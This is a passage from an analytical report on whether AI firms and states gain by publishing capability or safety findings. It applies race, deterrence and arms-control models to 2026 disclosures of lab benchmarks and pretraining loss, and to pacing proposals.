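Most of these benefits require every competitor to publish. A leader that publishes its capability findings alone gives up part of its lead and gets nothing back. Its rivals can still get ahead by adding private work to what they have read, so they still have a reason to hurry. Publishing alone doesn't help the leader in the test at the start of this section, because it lowers p and, Bostrom's argument suggests, raises D.

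Findings about safety are different, because the leader gains when its rivals use them. Suppose a leader in Gan's main case publishes a technique that makes everyone's safety research 25 percent more productive. If nobody changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories respond to the lower risk by racing harder, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Each laboratory's chance of surviving to collect anything still rises from 25 to 34 percent, and none falls behind the others. Bostrom likewise expects openness about safety measures to do good, although he worries about openness in code and science. The argument is weaker for a technique that also makes models more useful, since rivals could use it to compete.

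A leader could also trade its findings instead of publishing them. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can be self-enforcing because the leader can stop sharing if the follower breaks its promise. The leader would lose this leverage if it had already published everything. When technological leadership is very valuable, though, such a deal works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

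Publishing only news of progress has less predictable effects. As in races without a shared danger, it may make a follower give up or draw in rivals who had doubts. If the follower gives up, the leader can also take more care, but news of a small lead may force the leader to cut corners.

The most promising case is a leader that wants to slow down and can prove that it has. The models disagree about this case because they make different assumptions about how rivals respond. In Gan's main case, if one of the three laboratories commits to the coordinated pace, the other two reduce the share of their computing power spent on research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, but the committed laboratory's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 1 percent. By Gan's formulas, that laboratory's expected payoff drops by about a fifth.

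In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that stop for good, a rational rival that sees the leader stop may stop too. The leader's benefit from stopping first depends on how soon the rival notices, while its temptation to wait depends on how soon it would notice the rival stopping. A leader can therefore gain by making its own stop easy to see, even if its rival remains secretive. In the example with 8 percent trust, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival notices within about seven months on average. But the technology must already be dangerous enough that a rival left alone in the race would rather stop than continue.

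One-sided openness helps less with pacing. If only the leader lets inspectors in, the follower can be sure the leader is keeping its word but can still race in secret. How tempted the follower is to do so depends on how long the leader would take to find out, and the leader's own openness doesn't change that.

A leader would also find it harder to prove that it has stopped than to prove that it has succeeded. It can demonstrate a new capability without an inspection, but if it announces nothing new, it may have stopped or be hiding its best work. Fudenberg and Koh assume that news of a stop is always conclusive. To provide such proof, a real company would probably have to let outsiders check how it uses its computing power and convince its rivals that it has no other computers elsewhere.

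## Which assumptions hold between AI firms

Publishing can deter a rival only if the leader is well ahead, the rival can see the lead, and the rival would rather quit than continue from behind. The evidence for all three conditions is weak among AI firms in late 2026.

### How far apart the firms are

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place in October 2026, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Epoch AI's brief of November 11 put GPT-6 Astra at 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Google's three-point gap meant it was two or three months behind. By late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, had Anthropic and OpenAI level at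 174, which left Gemini 4 Argon eight points, or almost seven months, behind. Gaps measured this way jump with every release, so a firm that looks beaten can draw level within a month.

Which firm leads also depends on the task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The economic models assume a single race with one leader, but each of these firms leads in one of the two tasks.

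Open-weight models trail by somewhat more. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

To compare these lags with the earlier examples, they have to be turned into chances of winning. Gan's main case offers a rough way to do it, since each month of head start there multiplies a laboratory's odds by e^0.075. With one leader, one follower, a prize of 100 and a cost of 35, the follower's position is this:

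| Leader's head start | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's chance of winning | 44% | 39% | 29% | 21% |
| Follower's expected gain | 9 | 4 | −6 | −14 |

The follower would quit if it were more than about eight months behind, which is longer than any of the lags above. The overconfident follower from Lichtman and colleagues, with its 20 percent chance, would be more than 18 months behind. But Gan chose the figure of 0.075 to fit an assumed scenario. If a head start mattered twice as much, the follower would quit at a lag of just over four months, and several firms with open models should already have quit.

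### What rivals can see

Rivals can use public test scores to judge the models a firm has released, but a test becomes less informative as scores approach its ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, the general-knowledge test Habibi used to measure companies' leads. The best score rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to above 90 percent in 2025, and because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent. Two firms near that ceiling look equal however large the real gap between them, and firms have mostly stopped reporting the score.

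Unreleased models are harder still to judge. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures for several of them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gave the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. The charts also included Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. The Chinese technology outlet Synced listed the values in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

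| Model, 2026 | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, released in June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1, released in August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5, released in September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2, released in November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

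By September, Anthropic had an internal model that scored higher than anything it had released by early December. Its November internal model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. Anthropic's released models gained about 1.9 points a month between June and November, so this gap equals roughly three and a half months of progress, as much as the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed models. A rival that looked only at released models would have missed Anthropic's internal lead.

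Rivals had also misjudged how much computation went into training Claude models. Most of those released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. The strongest could still have taken more, as a commenter points out in the thread under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

AI firms deliberately withhold information that could help their competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. This is close to the capability disclosure described in earlier sections, with a trusted outsider vouching for a result while the firm keeps the details private.

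AI firms will probably become more secretive. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected laboratories to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Against this, researchers in ten interviews mentioned the pressure to earn money and satisfy investors, and some pointed to leaks and a culture of boasting. The sample is small, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

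Even when a firm publishes a number, rivals may misread it. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 on OpenAI's own text, 0.876 against 0.902 (lower is better), but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Most of o3's strength came from reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage of training that loss measures. Comparing models from different firms is harder still, because a model's loss depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into pieces.

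Deterrence depends more on whether a follower can tell where it stands relative to the leader than on the size of the lead. A follower that can't tell has no particular reason to conclude that it is losing. Henkel and Pangerl's interviewees raised this objection more often than any other.

### How fast methods spread

Rivals can learn within days that something works, but they take longer to learn to do it well. Several had reasoning models within six months of o1. Yet the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Others attribute Anthropic's faster gains to the AI agents that were by then helping its researchers. If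 nostalgebraist is right, s was high for the idea and much lower for the skill of applying it, at least in the first year.

Staff who change firms take some of the unpublished know-how with them. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired about a dozen researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and it introduced Muse Spark the following April. California law makes it hard for firms to stop such moves. In Britain, Google DeepMind held some staff to noncompete clauses lasting up to a year, Business Insider reported in April 2025. A firm that pays people not to work for a year must expect their knowledge to stay valuable for about that long.

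Distillation requires only access to a model, not staff or papers, so a firm that sells access has a positive s even if it publishes nothing. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected firms to respond by keeping their largest models internal and selling smaller ones distilled from them.

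Rivals also make discoveries on their own. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company, which doesn't yet have 100,000 chips, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, for about $0.5 million. Magic then scaled up tenfold and beat every public open base model on tests of text prediction. When outsiders can get this far alone, a secret is worth less to the firm that keeps it, so the firm gives up less by publishing it.

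How much a follower can do with a method depends on its computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A small firm that tried it might well conclude that it wasn't worth the trouble. Research itself also takes computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

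(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

On these assumed exponents, a follower with the same labour as the leader and half its computing power advances at 73 percent of the leader's speed, and one with a tenth of the computing power advances at 35 percent. If a publication let such a follower catch up, the follower would soon fall behind again. The leader could therefore more safely share research with rivals that have little computing power than with those that have a lot, but it cannot choose who reads what it publishes.

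Kaplan's figures make this somewhat less reassuring. If most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, then a firm that knew Anthropic's methods would need less computing power for the final training run than most people had supposed, though it would still need plenty for experiments. backslashN worries that, for this reason, plans to publish algorithms while monitoring large computing clusters may already be out of date.

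### Whether anyone quits

Some well-funded firms have stopped trying to build the best models, but there is no clear case of one stopping because a rival published proof of its lead.

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and the remaining company turned to business customers. Inflection's latest model was close to GPT-4 by then, so the company probably didn't change course because it had misjudged how far behind it was. The people Microsoft hired also stayed in the race, since they kept building models there.

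The Chinese start-up 01.AI comes closer to fitting the models of deterrence. In early 2025 it stopped pretraining its own large models and began selling services built on DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's publications may have persuaded it that competing was hopeless, but they also gave it a good model to use instead. The deterrence models leave out this second effect. A follower gives up less by quitting if it can use the leader's model for free. Even so, DeepSeek got only part of the benefit, because Moonshot, which faced the same news, kept training its own models.

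Apple is the best example of a rich firm that has partly stayed out of the race to build frontier models. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini, which Apple had judged the most capable foundation. Apple could test what it was buying, so Google did not need to publish to persuade it. Apple also makes most of its money from devices, so it may never have wanted to lead in AI as much as the other firms did.

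Meta, Amazon and Magic behave more like the followers in Doraszelski's model, who try harder when they are behind, than like followers who quit. Meta had more reason than most to be discouraged after its Llama models fell behind, but it responded by hiring and spending. Amazon now releases its own open-weight model, and Magic is trying to enter with far fewer chips than the leaders.

Two features of the industry probably explain this. One is that the loser of the race still earns something. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, so a firm with the third- or fifth-best model still has something to sell. The overconfident follower, whose true chance of winning is 20 percent, should quit if losing is worth nothing but stay if losing brings in more than about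 19, because 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 19 is just above its cost of 35.

Firms also commit to much of their spending in advance. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Money that a firm has to pay anyway isn't part of c, the cost of continuing. If 20 of the follower's 35 is already committed, continuing costs only 15, and the same follower expects to gain 5 by staying. Firms can resell computing power, which weakens this effect, but a follower would still quit only after much worse news than most firms are likely to hear.

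### Deterring one rival among several

Most of the models have two firms. An AI leader has at least four serious rivals, and more if one counts Chinese laboratories separately.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead of every rival, and a publication cuts this to three months (s = 0.5). Using Gan's odds again, and leaving out costs, the leader's chance of winning is as follows:

| Number of rivals | Silent | Publishes, one rival quits | Publishes, nobody quits | How sure it must be that one will quit |
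|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 100% | 56% | 12% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% | 39% | 32% |
| 4 | 28% | 29% | 24% | 77% |
| 6 | 21% | 20% | 17% | No certainty is enough |

With six rivals, the leader loses by publishing even if it knows one of them will quit, because publishing helps the other five catch up.

A capability disclosure that gave away nothing useful would avoid this loss, but the gain from deterring a rival would still be small. If one of four rivals dropped out, the leader's chance would rise only from 28 to 34 percent, because about two thirds of the departing rival's 18 percent chance would go to the other three. Each firm would therefore prefer that another firm deter the rival. If the news attracted a new firm instead, the leader's chance would fall to 24 percent.

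A leader would gain much more by deterring several rivals than by deterring one, and a single announcement can reach them all. But those rivals are likely to have different reasons for competing, such as Google's search business, Meta's advertising or a Chinese company's home market, so news that discourages one may not discourage the others.

### Google DeepMind's limits on publication

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for them to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. DeepMind still published much other work. The researchers said the purpose was to protect Google's competitive position, while the company said its policies preserved researchers'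 ability to publish.

The basic test at the start of this report predicts something like this. DeepMind had no patent to devalue and no reason to expect OpenAI to quit. Google pays for research from its own profits, so it also has no need to prove its quality to investors, which is the motive Bhattacharya and Ritter describe. The only remaining effect of publishing is that it lowers p.

In a race between three evenly matched firms with Gan's odds, a six-month embargo could raise one firm's chance of winning from 33 to 44 percent if it gave a full six months' head start. But rivals may make the same discovery during the embargo. If that takes four months on average, at a constant hazard rate, the head start averages about three months and the chance rises to about 39 percent. One paper is worth much less than a whole lead, so these figures are upper limits for a policy that withholds everything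 important.

DeepMind's new publication rules did the most harm to recruitment. Former staff told the newspaper that the rules had contributed to departures, and a researcher who can't publish has trouble building a career elsewhere. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared job offers to biologists and found that those that allowed more science came with lower pay. An AI firm that restricts publication presumably has to pay more or lose people, who take the unpublished findings with them. This may explain why DeepMind chose to delay publication rather than ban it.

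Concern about publicity also affected what DeepMind published. One employee said the company had stopped a paper that made Gemini look worse than GPT-4. Blocking such a paper doesn't keep a method from rivals, who already know how good GPT-4 is.

Little can be said about how rivals responded to the papers Google withheld, since they hadn't seen them. OpenAI was already secretive about its methods. DeepSeek kept publishing, so not every firm followed Google's restraint.

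### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Epoch AI and METR tested the model before the announcement, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes about Epoch AI. Anthropic published results but not the weights or the training method. The model's score on Anthropic's internal index was of limited use to outsiders, because the index rests mostly on private tests. Outsiders did not learn the model's pretraining loss until December, when it was given as 0.250, compared with 0.279 for the Claude models of early 2025.

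This was nearly the ideal capability disclosure because it revealed an achievement, outsiders checked it, and restricted access made distillation difficult, which kept s low. Epoch AI's review that June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

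If Lichtman and colleagues' reasoning applied, some follower should have quit, but none of the leading ones did. This fits the earlier figures, which imply that a follower seven months behind a single leader would still have a 37 percent chance, just enough to justify staying. In Gill's model, the announcement should have had no effect, since everyone already knew that Anthropic would continue.

Choi's model predicts the opposite, that proof of such an ability would lead rivals to pursue it. OpenAI's models improved quickly in the months after Mythos Preview was announced. But OpenAI's pretraining began to accelerate in about February, before the announcement, so Mythos Preview can't have started the acceleration. It could have encouraged OpenAI to spend more on hacking abilities in particular, but there is no public evidence either way.

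Safety explains the pattern of access well, since a firm that only wanted to frighten competitors would not have needed to choose partners who maintain important software. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, which also fits a plan to give defenders a head start. Barry's figures suggest that this head start could last about six or seven months against people who use open weights. The best open model in October was about as good at cybersecurity as closed models had been in March or April, although that doesn't prove it could match Mythos Preview itself.

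Other motives would have produced much the same announcement. A large model is expensive to run, and scarce computing power came up in ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues as a reason to keep one internal. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also implies that it is very good. Bhattacharya and Ritter's model covers this case fairly well, since investors could learn from the announcement that the firm was ahead while rivals learned little about how it got there. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. The listing came seven months after the announcement and had many other causes, so it can't show that the announcement benefited the company.

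### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and of one unreleased model. He acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but considered shared safety measures more urgent. He proposed that firms adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

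OpenAI measured the losses on text from its own code, so no other firm can run its models on the same test. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) and a colleague at METR fitted two straight lines to the released models and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The unreleased model's loss was 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a difference equal to a little over two months of progress at the new rate or 16 months at the old one.

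The curve doesn't show what caused the change. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that it mostly matches what people already knew. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, its president had described a model from about March as two years of research arriving at once, and larger training runs then followed. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know it is true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the bend might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but notes that the amount of test text was small.

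The models make quite different predictions about this disclosure:

- **Deterrence.** Rivals should ease off if they learn they are further behind than they thought. They couldn't compare themselves on this test, so there was little to discourage them.
- **Feasibility news.** Rivals that doubted whether pretraining still had much to give should now spend more on it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, read the record as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that it does. If gw is right, the best-informed rivals learned little, and the encouragement went mainly to smaller firms.
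- **Silence as a signal.** Once one leader publishes, others should follow so that nobody takes them for laggards.
- **Shared danger.** Firms should gain by revealing internal progress if this lets them slow down together.

Rivals' behaviour so far fits the last two best. People immediately called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, and one forecaster pointed out that OpenAI had now shared more than Anthropic. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve 12 days after Pachocki published OpenAI's, "responding in kind". As of December 5, people were still asking Google to do the same.

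The timing is suggestive because Anthropic had removed evidence from METR's assessment only a month earlier, to avoid helping competitors. One observer quoted by Mowshowitz suspects that this evidence included loss figures. If so, Anthropic kept them secret until OpenAI had spoken. But that is a guess, and Anthropic was not simply a reluctant follower, since in September its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already given figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

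Kaplan's reply was also good publicity. It revealed an internal model well ahead of Fable 5.2, which was already 3 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's index, although Epoch AI's index had the two level. Anthropic had tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the public ones. Each firm chose the test on which it published results, and neither firm's results made it look bad. OpenAI, which is still private but valued at over a trillion dollars, may also have had investors in mind, a few days after its main competitor's stock market listing. OpenAI therefore gave up less by disclosing than a purely altruistic account would suggest, though the safety reason may still be true.

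As 机器之心 summarizes Kaplan's objection, customers don't pay for low loss, so a firm under a limit could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how the last part of training works. To look worse on a test of finished abilities, the firm would have to make its product worse or lie. Loss is therefore a weak signal in the sense used in earlier sections, though here the firm's incentive is to appear behind.

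### What the calls for pacing change

In September 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for firms to slow down so that safety research could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms.

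OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level, so seeing each other's progress may help them to pace. But in the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that is strictly behind keeps racing until it catches up. Firms three to six months behind would therefore have little reason to slow down just because the leaders had published their progress.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. With Gan's odds and three evenly matched firms, a six-week delay lowers the delaying firm's chance of winning from 33 to about 31 percent. The delay is a sacrifice if the firm would otherwise have started on time, but it is small enough that a firm might make it for the goodwill alone.

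A pause may also erode the leader's advantage in a way that Gan's figure leaves out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that firms under a limit on loss would keep discovering better methods without using them. Other developers could obtain these methods through leaks or theft, and any firm that broke the agreement could catch up very fast. They still support OpenAI's proposal, but would prefer that it also restrict the build-up of unused methods.

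Outsiders have already had trouble telling whether a firm has paused or is keeping its progress secret. In mid-August the leading firms seemed to have slowed down, and Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wondered whether this was only temporary, noting that there was no formal agreement. That month, Anthropic had an internal model better than any it had released. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Until such evaluators can confirm when a training run starts, a rival has only Anthropic's word that it waited six weeks.

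## Which assumptions hold between states

A firm that expects to lose a race can save its money by quitting, but quitting doesn't protect a state that expects to lose a race for a military technology, because its rival will get the technology anyway. Governments also care about their power relative to other states, can spy and attack, and only partly control the firms that publish.

### The test for a state

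Let L be the harm a state suffers if its rival wins. A state that stays in the race expects pW − (1 − p)L − c, while one that quits loses L for certain. It therefore stays if

p(W + L) > c.

A firm with the overconfident follower's 20 percent chance of winning 100, at a cost of 35, should quit once it learns its true odds. A state in the same position should stay in the race if losing would do it more than 75 in harm, so a leader can't make it quit just by proving its lead. States do sometimes give up weapons programs, as Sweden did with its nuclear program in the 1960s, but usually because they feel safe enough without the weapon.

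Proof of a lead can also provoke a state. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state that can't keep pace may try to disrupt its rival's project or attack it, especially if it expects the project to give the rival a decisive military advantage. Let X be the expected cost to the leader of such attacks. A leading state then gains by publishing only if

p′(W′ + L) − c′ − X′ > p(W + L) − c − X.

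Suppose W and L are both 100, and a publication lowers the leader's chance of winning from 60 to 55 percent but changes nothing else. A firm would lose 5, but the state loses 10. In the models of deterrence, the leader gains most from convincing proof that the follower is far behind, but that proof may raise X by more than it saves. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge usually makes a race safer, but they consider how much care states take and leave out this danger.

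A government that cares about relative power also counts some of its rival's gains as losses. Let w be the weight it puts on those gains. If a publication adds 10 to the government's own economy and 12 to its rival's, the government gains 10 when w is 0 and loses 2 when w is 1.

Spying reduces how much the leader loses by publishing, because the rival may already have what the leader releases. If spies would have closed 40 percent of the gap anyway, a publication that closes half of it lowers the leader's chance only from 56 to 55 percent. The publication may still help states with weaker intelligence services.

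Finally, a company, rather than the government, may decide whether to release. A company judges a release by its own expected profit and has little reason to consider L or X.

### When the rival could counter what it sees

A rival firm benefits from a publication by copying it, but a rival state may be able to cancel the leader's advantage without copying anything. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) use the term "clandestine capabilities" for military advantages that may disappear once an adversary learns of them, whereas a new tank would still work. In the 1960s, for example, the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets responded, and the United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost.

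If the leader hides the capability, it deters nobody. If it only claims to have the capability, the adversary may not believe it, but proving the claim may teach the adversary how to respond.

Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that in a long peacetime competition, a state is more likely to reveal a capability when it could replace that capability and when it is unclear whether the adversary could counter it. As an invented example of how these conditions work together, suppose a capability is worth 50 to its owner, and revealing it would bring a political gain of 10. The table gives the expected military loss from revealing it.

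| | 60% chance that the rival counters it | 10% chance that the rival counters it |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 30, so conceal | 5, so reveal |
| A replacement does 80% of the job | 6, so reveal | 1, so reveal |

In 1983, after Soviet air defenses shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The disclosure revealed a replaceable capability. Green and Long point out that the United States had other ways to listen, and that the Soviet air defense forces tended to resist reform and would have found it expensive to change their codes and procedures. But the United States said nothing about CANOPY WING, an alleged program for disrupting Soviet military communications, because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited.

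The main evidence in *Conceal or Reveal?* is a long case study of American efforts against Soviet submarines, which fits both predictions. But it covers only one rivalry, and governments also reveal secrets for reasons that have little to do with the adversary. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) describes how Defense Secretary Harold Brown shocked the stealth aircraft program's managers by announcing the technology in August 1980, during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of the B-1 bomber's cancellation.

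A state can sometimes reveal what a technology can do without revealing how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests, for instance, revealing how far away a missile system can hit a ship while hiding the technical data. Such a capability disclosure is safest when knowing the result gives the adversary no clue about how to respond. The United States seems to have managed this with stealth aircraft. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system designed to detect them.

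An AI system that is very good at hacking is harder to reveal safely. Even if the owner doesn't name the software flaws it has found, rivals will know to look for flaws in their own systems. But if rivals can build a similar system within months, the owner would soon lose its advantage anyway, so it has less to protect. Green and Long's argument then supports announcing the system early if the political benefit is large, while keeping the particular flaws secret.

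### Inspections that reveal too much

Two states might agree to stop racing and let each other verify it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models why such agreements often fail. In the model, one state could arm in secret, and the other offers it a better settlement of their disputes in return for not arming. The second state can monitor the first from outside, with spies and satellites, or the first can allow inspections.

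Leaving out the discount for waiting, the state that could arm keeps its promise if

[λ + (1 − λ)τ]R ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in one period, τ is the chance that the other side detects a program that hasn't succeeded yet, and k is the cost of the program. G is what the state gains from a new weapon, and R is the reward it loses if the deal ends. In the model, a successful program soon becomes obvious, so the state loses R whether the program succeeds or is detected first.

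With made-up values of 10 percent for λ, 100 for G, 20 for R and 1 for k, monitoring must have at least a 39 percent chance of detecting the program. If the program could succeed faster, with a λ of 15 percent, the minimum rises to 65 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

The security requirement sets a maximum chance of detection. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it, or discover that the rest of the army is weaker than it looks. If they learn enough, their government will gain more by exploiting this information than by keeping the deal. If that happens once the chance of detection exceeds 50 percent, any level between 39 and 50 percent supports an agreement. If the same sites hold other secrets and the maximum falls to 30 percent, no level supports an agreement, even though both states would prefer one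 to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman find signs of this problem in three different settings. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. These three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, since states can also fail to agree for other reasons.

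AI seems to be a hard case. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships because warships are large and look different from civilian goods. AI models, like cyber weapons, lack these features. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states don't want to give up a technology's valuable civilian uses to control its military ones. An inspector who could tell whether a laboratory was training a forbidden model might also see how the laboratory trains its permitted ones.

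Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, arguing that a state project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This might be true of a secret government project at its own site, but it is less convincing for today's leading models, which companies train in commercial data centers and then adapt for both customers and governments.

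### Showing that a lead is not a threat

If proof of a lead could provoke an attack, a leader may want to prove instead that it won't use the lead to destroy its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could do this if it seemed likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area indefinitely. They claim only that other governments may fear AI will provide such an advantage, not that it will.

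Their model has three steps:

1. The leader is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing by dominating its rival, or aggressive. Only the leader knows which. It chooses a signal of restraint.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a war before the technology is ready.
3. If there was no war, the leader gets the technology and decides whether to use it against the rival.

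Suppose that dominating the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader, and that a war would cost each side 40. If the signal is a payment the leader never gets back, a restrained leader will pay up to 40 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader will pay up to 140, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate later. An aggressive leader will therefore match any payment a restrained leader is willing to make, so the rival learns nothing from it.

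A penalty that the leader faces only if it breaks its promise works better. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive leader does best to keep its promise. The rival still can't tell which type of leader it faces, but it no longer needs to know. An aggressive leader would reveal its type by refusing to promise only if the penalty were at least 140 and the leader preferred an immediate war to leaving its advantage unused.

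Such a penalty is hard to find. A state normally keeps promises partly because other states can punish it later, but a state that dominates them has little to fear. Money that seems like a fortune now may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. Patell and Guest therefore consider handing something valuable to a third party. The United States could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. Patell and Guest consider this arrangement very unlikely today, and the United States might also be able to take the chips back by force.

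Leaders can also change. Suppose that being dominated would be a loss of 400 for the rival. Since war is a loss of 40, the rival should attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 10 percent. A restrained president's promise may therefore fail to reassure it if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the next president will be aggressive. This problem is worst for promises that rely on the character of the people making them, though Patell and Guest present it as a general weakness of signals. A penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive leader would also restrain an aggressive successor, unless the successor valued dominance even more.

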